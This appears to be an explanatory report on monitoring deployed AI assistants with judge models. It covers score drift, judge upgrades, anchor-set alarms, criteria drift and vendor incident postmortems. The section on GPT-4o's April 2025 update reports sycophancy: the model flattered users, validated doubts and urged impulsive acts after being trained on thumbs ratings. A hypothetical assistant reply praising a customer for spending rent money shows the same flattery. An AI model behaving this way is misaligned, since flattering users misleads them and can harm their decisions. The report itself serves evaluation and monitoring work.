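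A company needs human labels to find out which single judge is best. If it has few labels, it may reasonably prefer a panel of two or three models from different developers, which protects it from choosing a bad judge. A second judge would double the shop's bill, and some of that money might be better spent on paying staff to label more replies.

A panel's disagreements can also help staff decide what to read. *Who Judges the Judges?* proposes sending answers to a person when the judges are split. Its evidence is thin, because its four small judges matched the reference labels only 52% to 69% of the time on 49 cases. The approach also misses any error the judges share. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time, so staff should check some unanimous verdicts too.

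## When a score moves, what has changed?

Suppose the judge passed 90% of the shop's sampled answers one Monday and 85% the next. If the lower figure persists, this is *score drift*, a lasting change in a monitored score, whatever its cause. The assistant may have become worse, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

| Possible cause | Example | How the shop can check |
|---|---|---|
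| The product | A new model, prompt or search index | Have the assistant answer a fixed set of questions again |
| The mix of requests | More complicated returns after Christmas | Compare the pass rates for each type of question |
| The judge | A new version of the judge model | Have the judge score a fixed set of answers again |
| The rubric | A stricter definition of "friendly" | Score the same answers with the old and new rubrics |
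| Chance | An unlucky sample | Calculate the margin of error and score more answers |

The shop should check the judge before the product, because the product check produces new answers that the judge has to score, and a change in the judge would distort those scores too. Two causes can also occur in the same week and partly cancel out, for example if the assistant gets worse while the judge becomes more lenient.

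Chance is the easiest cause to assess. With 1,000 scored answers on each day, the margin of error on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √( 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 ) = 2.9 points

A fall of five points is therefore probably real. A fall from 90% to 88% might not be, since the margin for that comparison is 2.7 points. If the shop tests six scores a day at this standard, it should expect a false alarm about every three days.

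### The same assistant with harder questions

Suppose the judge passes 95% of the assistant's answers to easy questions, such as when the shop opens, and 70% of its answers to hard ones, such as whether a customer can return one item from a bundle. In December, 80% of the questions are easy. In January, when customers return their presents, only 60% of the questions are easy.

| Type of question | Pass rate in both months | December answers a day | Failed | January answers a day | Failed |
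|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 16,000 | 800 | 12,000 | 600 |
| Hard | 70% | 4,000 | 1,200 | 8,000 | 2,400 |
| All | 90%, then 85% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 3,000 |

The overall pass rate falls by five points even though the assistant handles each type of question as well as before. Going back to last month's model would not help. The fall still matters, because 1,000 more customers a day get a failed answer. The shop needs the overall pass rate to know how many customers it is failing, and the rate for each type of question to know whether the assistant has changed.

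When both things happen at once, the shop can split the change into two parts:

change = sum of (new share − old share) × old pass rate + sum of new share × (new pass rate − old pass rate)

Each sum runs over the types of question. The first part is the effect of the mix, which is −0.2 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = −5 points here. The second part is the change within the groups, which is zero here. If the pass rate for hard questions had also dropped from 70% to 65%, the overall pass rate would be 83%, with five points of the fall due to the mix and two due to worse answers. Using the old shares in the second part would instead attribute six points to the mix and one to worse answers, so the shop should use the same formula every time.

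The split can also mislead when the questions within a group change. If January's hard questions are harder than December's, the pass rate for that group will fall and the assistant will seem to have got worse. If the shop still has the previous version of the assistant, it can check by having both versions answer a few hundred of January's questions offline. If they do equally badly, the change in questions caused the drop.

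Alarms don't usually distinguish a change in the model from a change in its inputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests an alarm based on prediction-powered inference by adding, partway through the stream, questions that a larger related model had failed to answer. The alarm went off correctly, because the error rate had risen, but the monitored model had not changed.

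### A safety score that changes direction

A score can also move because its definition has changed. For example, a score of 1 on Google's safety metric meant safe in version 1 and means a violation in version 3. Google Cloud documents the reversal, but customers who haven't pinned version 1 get the new meaning automatically.

If two answers in a sample of 1,000 were unsafe, and both versions caught them, the average would be 0.998 in version 1 and 0.002 in version 3. A team with an alert for any score under 0.95 would be alerted immediately and would probably soon find the reason. A mixture of versions could be harder to diagnose. Version 3 needs Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google Cloud tells customers to pin the older version in locations where that model isn't available. A company that scored its traffic in two locations could then have two safety charts with opposite meanings and a combined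 average of about 0.5. This example describes a hazard in the design, not an actual customer incident.

Subtracting the new score from 1 doesn't make the two versions comparable, because version 3 no longer checks for personal data and now checks for medical advice, among other changes. Suppose that in a month's sample of 30,000 answers, version 1 would flag nine for revealing a customer's address and three for harassment. Version 3 would not flag the nine, but it would flag the same three and perhaps six more for medical advice. The count would fall from 12 to nine, an apparent improvement of 25%, even though nine answers still revealed a customer's address.

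The judge model changed as well, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash. It also changed for Google's general quality, instruction following and grounding metrics, whose inputs and number of calls stayed the same. Their charts might show a step on the day of the change, with nothing in the metrics' names to explain it.

The shop can protect itself by pinning each version and storing the metric version, the judge model and the rubric with every score. Before it moves to a new version, it should score the same few thousand answers with both versions and mark the difference on the chart. Pinning works only while the old judge is available. The essay-scoring study in *LLM Judges as Raters* lost access to one of its 12 judges, Claude Sonnet 4, partway through. The provider classed it as a legacy model and closed access after the Portuguese essays were scored but before the English ones were.

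### What happens when the judge is upgraded

When a score moves after a change of judge, the new judge may be more capable, biased in a different way, or weak on a particular kind of material, and you can't tell which from the score alone. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this *evaluator-replacement ambiguity*. They found that a newer judge isn't necessarily a better one. Across a series of releases from the Chinese company MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, no step from one release to the next reliably improved the model's agreement with people.

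The software around the judge can also make a score change harder to explain. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. If the software couldn't read a verdict in the first round, it recorded a win for answer A. The debates shifted some results by about 30 percentage points, but the software hadn't saved the judges' raw replies, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the shift came from unreadable verdicts. The shop could have the same problem if its software counted unreadable verdicts as passes and a new judge formatted its replies differently. It should save the raw replies and chart the number of unreadable verdicts.

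Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what exactly changes in an upgrade. They took three open models and their successors and had each version score the same machine-learning research proposals, which came from conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed. They describe a judge's score as

score = g( w · z + b )

Here *z* is the judge's assessment of an answer on each criterion, *w* is the weight each criterion gets, *b* is an offset, and *g* turns the result into a point on the scale. An upgrade can change any of the last three, and each change needs a different remedy:

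- **Origin:** the offset moves, so all the scores go up or down together. If the shop's new judge simply gave every reply half a point less, the shop could *calibrate* it by adding half a point.
- **Order:** the weights move, so some answers change places. A judge that gave more weight to tone might put the friendly 60-day reply above the curt but correct one. No formula can work out the new scores from the old ones, because two replies with the same old score may now have different scores. The shop has to *rescore* its old answers with the new judge, or keep the old judge.
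- **Resolution:** the scale flattens, so good and bad answers get nearly the same score. Calibration can't restore a difference that is no longer there, and the shop should *withhold* the new judge.

Each of the three upgrades in the study showed mainly one of these failures. The table gives the change in average score, in standard deviations, and the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed. It also shows how far that share exceeded the share that changed when the same version was run twice.

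| Upgrade | Average score | Top 30% that changed | Beyond run-to-run changes | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points | Origin |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 35 points | Order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points | Resolution |

Gemma is the clearest example of why averages aren't enough. The new version scored the weakest proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old one did and the strongest 0.43 higher, but its average hardly moved, so a dashboard tracking only the average would have shown almost nothing. The new version was also much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, so a large change in the ranking isn't always for the worse.

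The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects were, if anything, slightly better than its predecessor's at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. An engineer who read a few explanations would have found them convincing, even though the scores were no longer useful. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in scores, and the same upgrade didn't collapse the scores on code reviews. The shop therefore has to test a new judge on its own replies rather than rely on somebody else's test.

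Calibration also has limits. For Qwen, a correction fitted on 24 specially chosen proposals slightly increased the error in the average score, while one fitted on 40 ordinary proposals typically removed about three-quarters of it. But even a correction fitted on the whole collection accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores had changed. A calibrated judge may therefore be good enough for a daily average but still fail different replies than the old judge did.

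Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls before a new judge goes into use. The company has it score a fixed set of examples and asks three questions in order:

1. Do more than half the scores fall on one value, or does the judge barely separate examples known to be good from those known to be bad? If so, it should not use the judge.
2. Do the old and new judges rank the examples less consistently than each judge does when run twice? If so, it should rescore or stay with the old judge.
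3. Do the two judges disagree about more than 10% of the examples at the cut-off that matters? If so, it should calibrate.

They settled these thresholds after seeing some of their results, then tried them on an upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The new version was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the test examples, and the procedure recommended calibration. On a larger set of proposals, 33% of the decisions at the cut-off differed between the two versions. Calibration was useful, but 19% still differed.

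The first question needs adapting for yes-or-no verdicts. The shop's judge normally passes about 90% of replies, so most of its verdicts are the same even when it works well. A collapsed judge might pass 99% of replies, which would look like a great improvement on a dashboard. The test needs enough known bad replies to show whether the new judge still fails them.

### An anchor set and a continuous alarm

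All this assumes the company knows the judge is about to change. But a provider may update a model without changing the name customers use for it, and AWS improves its built-in evaluators on its own schedule. To detect such a change, a company can keep an *anchor set*, a fixed set of the assistant's old answers, with human labels, that the judge scores repeatedly. Because the answers stay the same, the judge has changed if their scores move by more than chance would explain.

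Rescoring even a small fixed set can reveal that the judge has changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* compares five pairs of older and newer judge models, and in every pair the newer one was stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. Rescoring 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, and detecting the smallest took about 100. In one test, switching judges made a group of students appear to have declined by 133 points. Calibrating the new judge on anchor essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points.

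But checking anchors every day brings back the problem of false alarms. A test at the usual 95% level has a 5% chance of going off by mistake each time. After 27 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes an alarm that a company can check as often as it likes, along with a rule for deciding whether the product or the judge has changed. It works like this:

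1. Before monitoring starts, people label an anchor set (200 answers in the main tests) and the judge scores it. The average difference between the judge's scores and the people's is the usual gap.
2. After every five live answers, the current judge rescores one anchor, picked at random.
3. The software updates a running total of the evidence that the gap has changed.
4. A second set of totals tracks the evidence that the live answers have got worse.
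5. When a total passes its threshold, a rule decides what to blame.

The running total in step 3 works like a gambler's winnings. It starts at 1, and the software bets that the judge has become stricter:

new total = old total × ( 1 + bet × (usual gap − latest gap) )

The software must set the size of each bet before the next score arrives. Suppose the judge's scores used to match people's on average, and the judge now scores an anchor 0.25 lower than people do on a scale from 0 to 1. With a bet of 1, the total grows by 25%. Twenty-one such results in a row would take it from 1 to 108. Real scores vary more than this, so the total goes down as well as up.

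If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the total has no tendency to grow. Under Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the total then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the betting continues. Li's main test keeps ten totals, two for each of five criteria, with one betting that the judge has become stricter and the other that it has become more lenient. With a threshold of 100 for each total, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. Statisticians call such a method *anytime-valid* because the limit holds no matter when or how often somebody checks the totals.

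The rule in step 5 has three possible results. If no alarm goes off, the software reports no change. If the anchor alarm goes off, it attributes the change to the judge. If only the alarm for live answers goes off, it waits for a set number of answers, 300 in the best results, so that the anchor alarm has time to go off too. If the anchor alarm still hasn't gone off by then, the software attributes the change to the product.

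The wait is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of the live answers, and the alarm on those scores may go off first. If both the product and the judge have changed, the rule attributes the alarm to the judge. The shop would then have to measure the new judge's errors before drawing any conclusions about the assistant, just as it must before using the correction formula. A verdict of "product" can also mean that the questions changed, not the assistant. Li's software tracks each topic separately, so a shift from easy topics to hard ones wouldn't set off the alarm, but harder questions within a topic would.

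### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 answers in which something changed after the 300th. In one test, the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria. The anchors detected the switch in 60 of 60 streams on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant answers with human ratings, typically after about 500 answers, and in 50 of 60 on a set of summaries.

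The number of anchors made a big difference. With only 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 answers, the method detected the switch in four of 60 streams on each dataset. At the shop's rate of 1,000 scored answers a day, the larger setting would add 200 judgements a day and detect a change of this size in about half a day.

The switch to a lenient judge was an easy test of the rule for assigning blame, because a lenient judge raises scores and the alarm for live answers responds only to falling ones. Li therefore ran a harder test by giving the same judge a stricter prompt, which lowered the scores of the live answers and could easily have been mistaken for a worse product. With a wait of 300 answers, the rule correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 streams on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on the summaries. With a wait of only 50, it wrongly attributed the drop to the product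 in 29 of the 120 HelpSteer2 streams.

Li compared the betting method with a rolling test, which repeats an ordinary significance test on the most recent anchor scores each time a new one arrives. On streams where nothing changed, the rolling test raised a false alarm 75% of the time on HelpSteer2 and 67% on the summaries, compared with 3% for the betting method. An older method called Page–Hinkley had a false alarm rate of 8% on HelpSteer2, but it detected the switch to the lenient judge only 8% of the time. The rolling test reacted faster to real changes than the betting method did.

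These results come from a simulation. The two changes of judge were real, but Li chose when they happened and built the streams from existing datasets. The declines in the product were more artificial, because Li created them by picking answers that the strong judge had rated badly and a cheaper judge had rated well. In a live system, a provider might roll out a change gradually or alter several things at once, and no published trial shows how well the method would work under those conditions.

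The human labels can also go out of date. If the shop decided that replies no longer had to offer a colleague's help, and updated the judge's prompt, the judge's scores would rightly differ from the old labels. The totals also combine all topics, so a change in the judge that affected only warranty questions might go unnoticed for a long time.

### Requests that the anchors don't cover

An anchor set consists of old answers to old questions, so it can't show whether the judge scores new answers accurately. Suppose the shop starts selling phone contracts. The judge may be bad at checking replies about cancellation fees but still score the 200 old replies about kettles and deliveries as before. The anchor alarm would correctly stay silent because the judge hasn't changed.

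Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, count this as a form of *judge drift*, in which an unchanged judge agrees less with people as the stream of cases changes. They used material close to the shop's, 600 German and English conversations with online-shopping chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They had judges score streams of 500 turns from these conversations, and arranged the streams so that the typical human rating changed abruptly after item 214.

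In one set-up, GPT-5.4 nano was the judge, and a stronger model periodically rewrote its rubric using people's ratings. On one type of stream, the judge's average error rose from 0.38 points just before the conversations changed to 0.67 just after, although the model and its prompt stayed the same. By then the rewritten prompt was doing slightly worse than the original, which suggests that the rewriting had fitted it too closely to the earlier conversations. Further rewriting reduced the error to 0.48 by the end of the stream.

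All 12 tested combinations of judge and method lost part of their advantage over the original prompt straight after the change. All were ahead of it again by the end, though most didn't recover completely. It also helped to rewrite the prompt in response to errors instead of on a fixed schedule. One method had an average error of 0.53 with the schedule, and 0.47 when it rewrote the prompt whenever the error over the last 20 items rose above 0.4.

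That rule needs a human rating for every item. In the experiment, the ratings arrived immediately and counted as correct, but the shop would have only a few a day, some of them late or disputed. Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge this. They also used only one collection of conversations and a change they had created themselves. The experiment shows that an unchanged judge can become much less accurate, but not how often this happens in practice.

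The shop can guard against it by labelling a small random sample of new replies each week and comparing those labels with the judge's verdicts. If the judge agrees with the labels on the anchors but often disagrees on the new replies, the requests have probably changed in ways the judge can't handle. The shop can then improve the judge's prompt, but it has to rescore the anchors and some older replies with the new prompt, or the repair will look like a change in the assistant on the chart.

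### Standards that change as people grade

The people who write the labels can change as well. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine professionals who work with language models built automatic checks for a task that involved picking out names from tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool used their marks to choose among checks that GPT-4 had written.

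Many participants changed their minds about what counted as good while they were marking outputs. Five of the nine wanted to change an existing rule. For example, two participants at first failed any output in which the model had picked out something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Five participants discovered new kinds of mistakes and wanted to add rules for them.

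Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover those criteria by grading. The researchers doubt that more time would have solved the problem, because participants were adapting their rules to what this particular model produced. A new model makes new kinds of mistakes, which may change the rules again. The study was small and used a task the researchers chose, so it can't show how fast criteria change in a company that has graded the same kind of answer for a year. The mechanism is plausible, though, since teachers sometimes adjust a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays.

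At the shop, staff might at first pass a reply only if it says "I can pass you to a colleague". After reading a few hundred replies, they might decide that "just message us again if you need help" is good enough. If they add this to the judge's prompt, the pass rate goes up even though the replies are the same. If they change only their own labels, the judge appears to have become too strict.

The shop should allow such changes, since the later standard is often better, and it can give each version of the rubric a number and a date. When it adopts a new version, it can score one day's sample with both the old and the new. If 90% of the replies pass under the old rubric and 93% under the new one, the change of rubric raised that day's score by three points. Staff should also relabel the anchors that the change affects. One participant in the study gave some outputs a bad mark only to stay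 consistent with earlier marks, which is a sign that the written rule needs to change.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The best-known argument over a falling score involved most of these problems. In July 2023, three researchers reported that GPT-4 had changed dramatically between its March and June versions. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports their most striking result: the March version correctly identified 97.6% of about 500 prime numbers as prime, and the June version 2.4%. Many users took this as proof of what they already suspected, that OpenAI had weakened the model to save money. The company denied it.

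Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noted that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero. On 500 numbers that weren't prime, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the default guess had changed.

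The revised version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used equal numbers of primes and non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, close to guessing, and the June version called nearly every number non-prime. This is a much smaller fall than the earlier one from 97.6% to 2.4%, but Narayanan and Kapoor's test had found no decline at all. The choice of numbers probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues picked non-primes at random, so many were easy to spot because they ended in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. The March version may have recognised easy non-primes but not hard ones, in which case whether a test found a decline depended on its mix of questions.

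The result of the coding test depended on the scoring rule. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code that stopped it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June figure was 70%, higher than in March. In a third test, the model had to answer yes or no in square brackets. Its score fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version, although it still used the brackets, had started to capitalize the first letter of its answer.

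Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capability, meaning what it can do, and its behaviour, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt. They saw no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability, but they agreed that a change in behaviour can do just as much damage to a product. If a company's software ran GPT-4's code without removing the formatting marks, most of that code would have stopped working, even though the code inside the marks was better than before.

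People outside OpenAI could check the claim because the company offered dated copies of both versions and the researchers had published their questions and the models' answers. The shop can check its own scores the same way if it keeps a sample of old answers, the exact rubric and the version of the judge that scored them.

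## How did deployed assistants get worse without the scores showing it?

Users of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants have complained, correctly, that an assistant had got worse while the company's own tests looked normal. The opposite happened in the earlier 2023 dispute, when GPT-4's test scores collapsed but nobody could show that the model had lost any ability. Both companies explained in some detail what had gone wrong, but they chose what to disclose and didn't publish the underlying scores.

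### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

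The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward signal, a score that training teaches the model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes give agreeable answers high ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the offline tests generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The only warning came from staff who tried the model by hand, some of whom felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No test in the release process tracked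 sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI gave users' reactions more weight than testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests use thumbs ratings among other measures, and the update had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings. The test was therefore a poor way to detect a fault that those ratings had probably helped to cause.

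OpenAI spent the two days after the release watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. So monitoring after release did expose the problem within a few days. OpenAI doesn't mention a judge scoring live answers or say how much of the evidence came from complaints.

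A judge with an ordinary rubric might not have helped. Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that he is about to spend his rent money on a coffee machine, and it replies, "What a brilliant idea! You deserve it, and you can return it within 30 days." The reply is friendly, short and grounded in the policy, and it breaks none of the six safety rules on Google's list. To catch it, someone at the shop would have to think of adding a criterion about encouraging purchases that customers say they can't afford.

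OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems, such as unreliability or a bad personality, block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It said it would give hand testing more weight and announce even small updates. For some releases, it may first offer the model to volunteers.

### Three server faults at Anthropic

Users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the reports to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models, rather than to any change in the models.

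| Fault | Began | Effect | Known reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; share not published | 2 September |
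| Compiler fault in the choice of the next token | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; share not published | 4 to 12 September |

The compiler fault shows why a test can miss a real problem. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks from the most likely ones. On Google's TPU chips, parts of this software worked at different levels of numerical precision and could rank different tokens as most likely. When that happened, the software sometimes dropped the best token. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. Its engineers removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a second fault, in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong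 results, but only under certain conditions, so the same prompt could work on one run and fail on the next.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It says its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent might write a broken line, then notice and fix it. A test that checks only the finished program would record a pass, even though the user waited longer and paid for more tokens. Anthropic also acknowledges relying too heavily on noisy evaluations.

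The misrouted requests would have been hard to see in any overall average. Suppose the shop's assistant had the same fault, and a quarter of the misrouted answers went from a pass to a fail. With 0.8% of requests affected, a 90% pass rate would fall to 89.8%. To tell this drop from chance, the shop would need about 170,000 scored answers each from before and after the fault, or nearly six months of scores for each period. With 16% of requests affected for a whole day, the pass rate would fall to 86%, and the shop would probably notice at once.

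Splitting the scores by server would make the small fault much easier to find. About eight of the shop's 1,000 sampled answers a day would come from the wrong servers, and their pass rate would be 65% instead of 90%. A week of scores would be enough to see the difference, if each trace recorded which server produced the answer.

A small share of requests can also affect many people. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even if messages were misrouted independently at a constant rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of being affected. But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users got one bad answer after another while others got none, which made the reports look contradictory.

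The complaints were also hard to interpret. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, by the programmer Willison, quotes a notice from Anthropic confirming that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests for 56.5 hours from 25 August. Willison found the confirmation notable because such complaints often prove unfounded. Anthropic couldn't at first tell the early reports from normal variation, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day engineers changed how they spread traffic across servers, but nobody immediately connected the two because the change was routine.

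Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers. A judge model could have scored those conversations without an engineer reading them, but someone would probably still have had to read some of the bad answers to find the cause.

Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. It also promised to build better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy, and to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. These evaluations presumably send test prompts through the servers that customers use, so they would catch a faulty server only if some of the prompts reached it. They also wouldn't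 show how well Claude handles new kinds of requests.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic received a second run of complaints in spring 2026, this time about its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, but these were changes to the product around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default *effort*, the setting that controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, and internal tests had shown that medium effort was much faster and slightly less capable on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and it reversed the change on 7 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude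 Code Quality Complaints* reports that Anthropic's internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three problems. That isn't quite right for the effort setting, because the tests had detected a loss and Anthropic had underestimated how much users would mind.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to how Claude Code keeps its earlier reasoning, which helps Claude remember why it made each edit. To reduce the cost of returning to an old session, the program was supposed to clear this reasoning once if the session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, a bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to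 reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

Tracking cache use, an ordinary software measurement, might have helped here. The cache stores already-processed text so that repeated requests take less computation, and the program lost this benefit each time it discarded reasoning. Anthropic thinks this explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected. A chart of cache use in sessions that had been idle could have shown a sharp change without anyone having to evaluate the answers.

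Anthropic added the length limit on 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7. The model tended to write a lot, so an instruction in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

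A drop of this size is easy to miss. If a model completed 70% of its test tasks, a company would need about 1,800 tasks per version before a three-point drop exceeded the usual margin of error. With 100 tasks per version, the margin would be 13 points. Running the same tasks on both versions reduces the number needed, but it doesn't help if the set leaves out the kind of task that the new version does worse. Anthropic didn't publish the size of either set, so outsiders can't tell whether the first one was too small or too narrow.

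Users could find some evidence in their own records. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files right away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes. A company could chart which tools its agent uses, and in what order, across all its live traffic.

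Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and tests the effect of each line. It promised a longer trial period and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable. More of its staff will also use the exact version the public gets.

### Which instruments failed?

None of the three accounts describes a judge that scored live answers and missed the fault. The failures were mostly in the checks before release, and user feedback exposed or helped expose every fault.

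| Instrument | GPT-4o, 2025 | Anthropic's servers, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | Missed the decline | Slight loss from lower effort; no loss from the length limit until Anthropic used a broader set |
| A/B tests | Users seemed to like the update | None reported | None reported |
| Use by staff | Some testers felt that something was off | Spot checks missed the faults | Didn't reproduce the problems at first |
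| Feedback after release | Helped reveal the fault within days | Reports from early August, investigation in late August | Reports under investigation from early March |
| Judge scoring live answers | None reported | None reported | None reported |

These failures need different remedies. Nobody measured sycophancy in the GPT-4o release process, so a larger test set of the same kind would still have missed it. The misrouted requests at Anthropic affected a small group, whose bad answers disappear in an average over all traffic. Separate scores for each server would have been more useful there than a new criterion. The length limit passed because the first set of tests wasn't sensitive to the loss in quality, and the remedy there is more tasks or more varied ones.

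Part of the difficulty with the lost reasoning was that staff and customers were using different software. OpenAI faced the same risk when users complained about Codex, its coding agent, around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics had shown a problem. OpenAI moved all its staff to the same setup as outside users and removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of a program on or off for some people. It also changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that ran it.

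The Codex team found several small problems rather than one large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Long sessions suffered when Codex repeatedly replaced the conversation with a summary, and sessions with such summaries were becoming more common. A bug could also make the model switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Other suspected causes, including recent changes to the prompt, had no measurable effect. User complaints can therefore point to real faults without showing that the model itself has become worse.

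Complaints also depend on someone watching the model's work. A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with Claude Code can see and correct poor work, while an automated job may carry the mistake through several more tasks before anyone notices. For agents that run unattended, companies probably can't rely on complaints as much as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

The remaining cause was how people weighed the evidence. OpenAI had heard doubts from its testers, and Anthropic had seen slightly worse test results at medium effort, but both went ahead because another measure looked better. A more accurate judge wouldn't prevent that kind of mistake.

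### A judge's warnings with nowhere to go

One detailed account of a judge model whose warnings had no effect comes from *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026). It covers an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The product was in use, but the study's conversations, each five to nine messages long, came from a program that simulated customers.

The judge gave each conversation a pass or fail for understanding the customer's intent, for brand voice and for personalisation. It could also note a suspected bug, and did so in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the contents of the cart or the order confirmation step. There was no score for either, so 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice".

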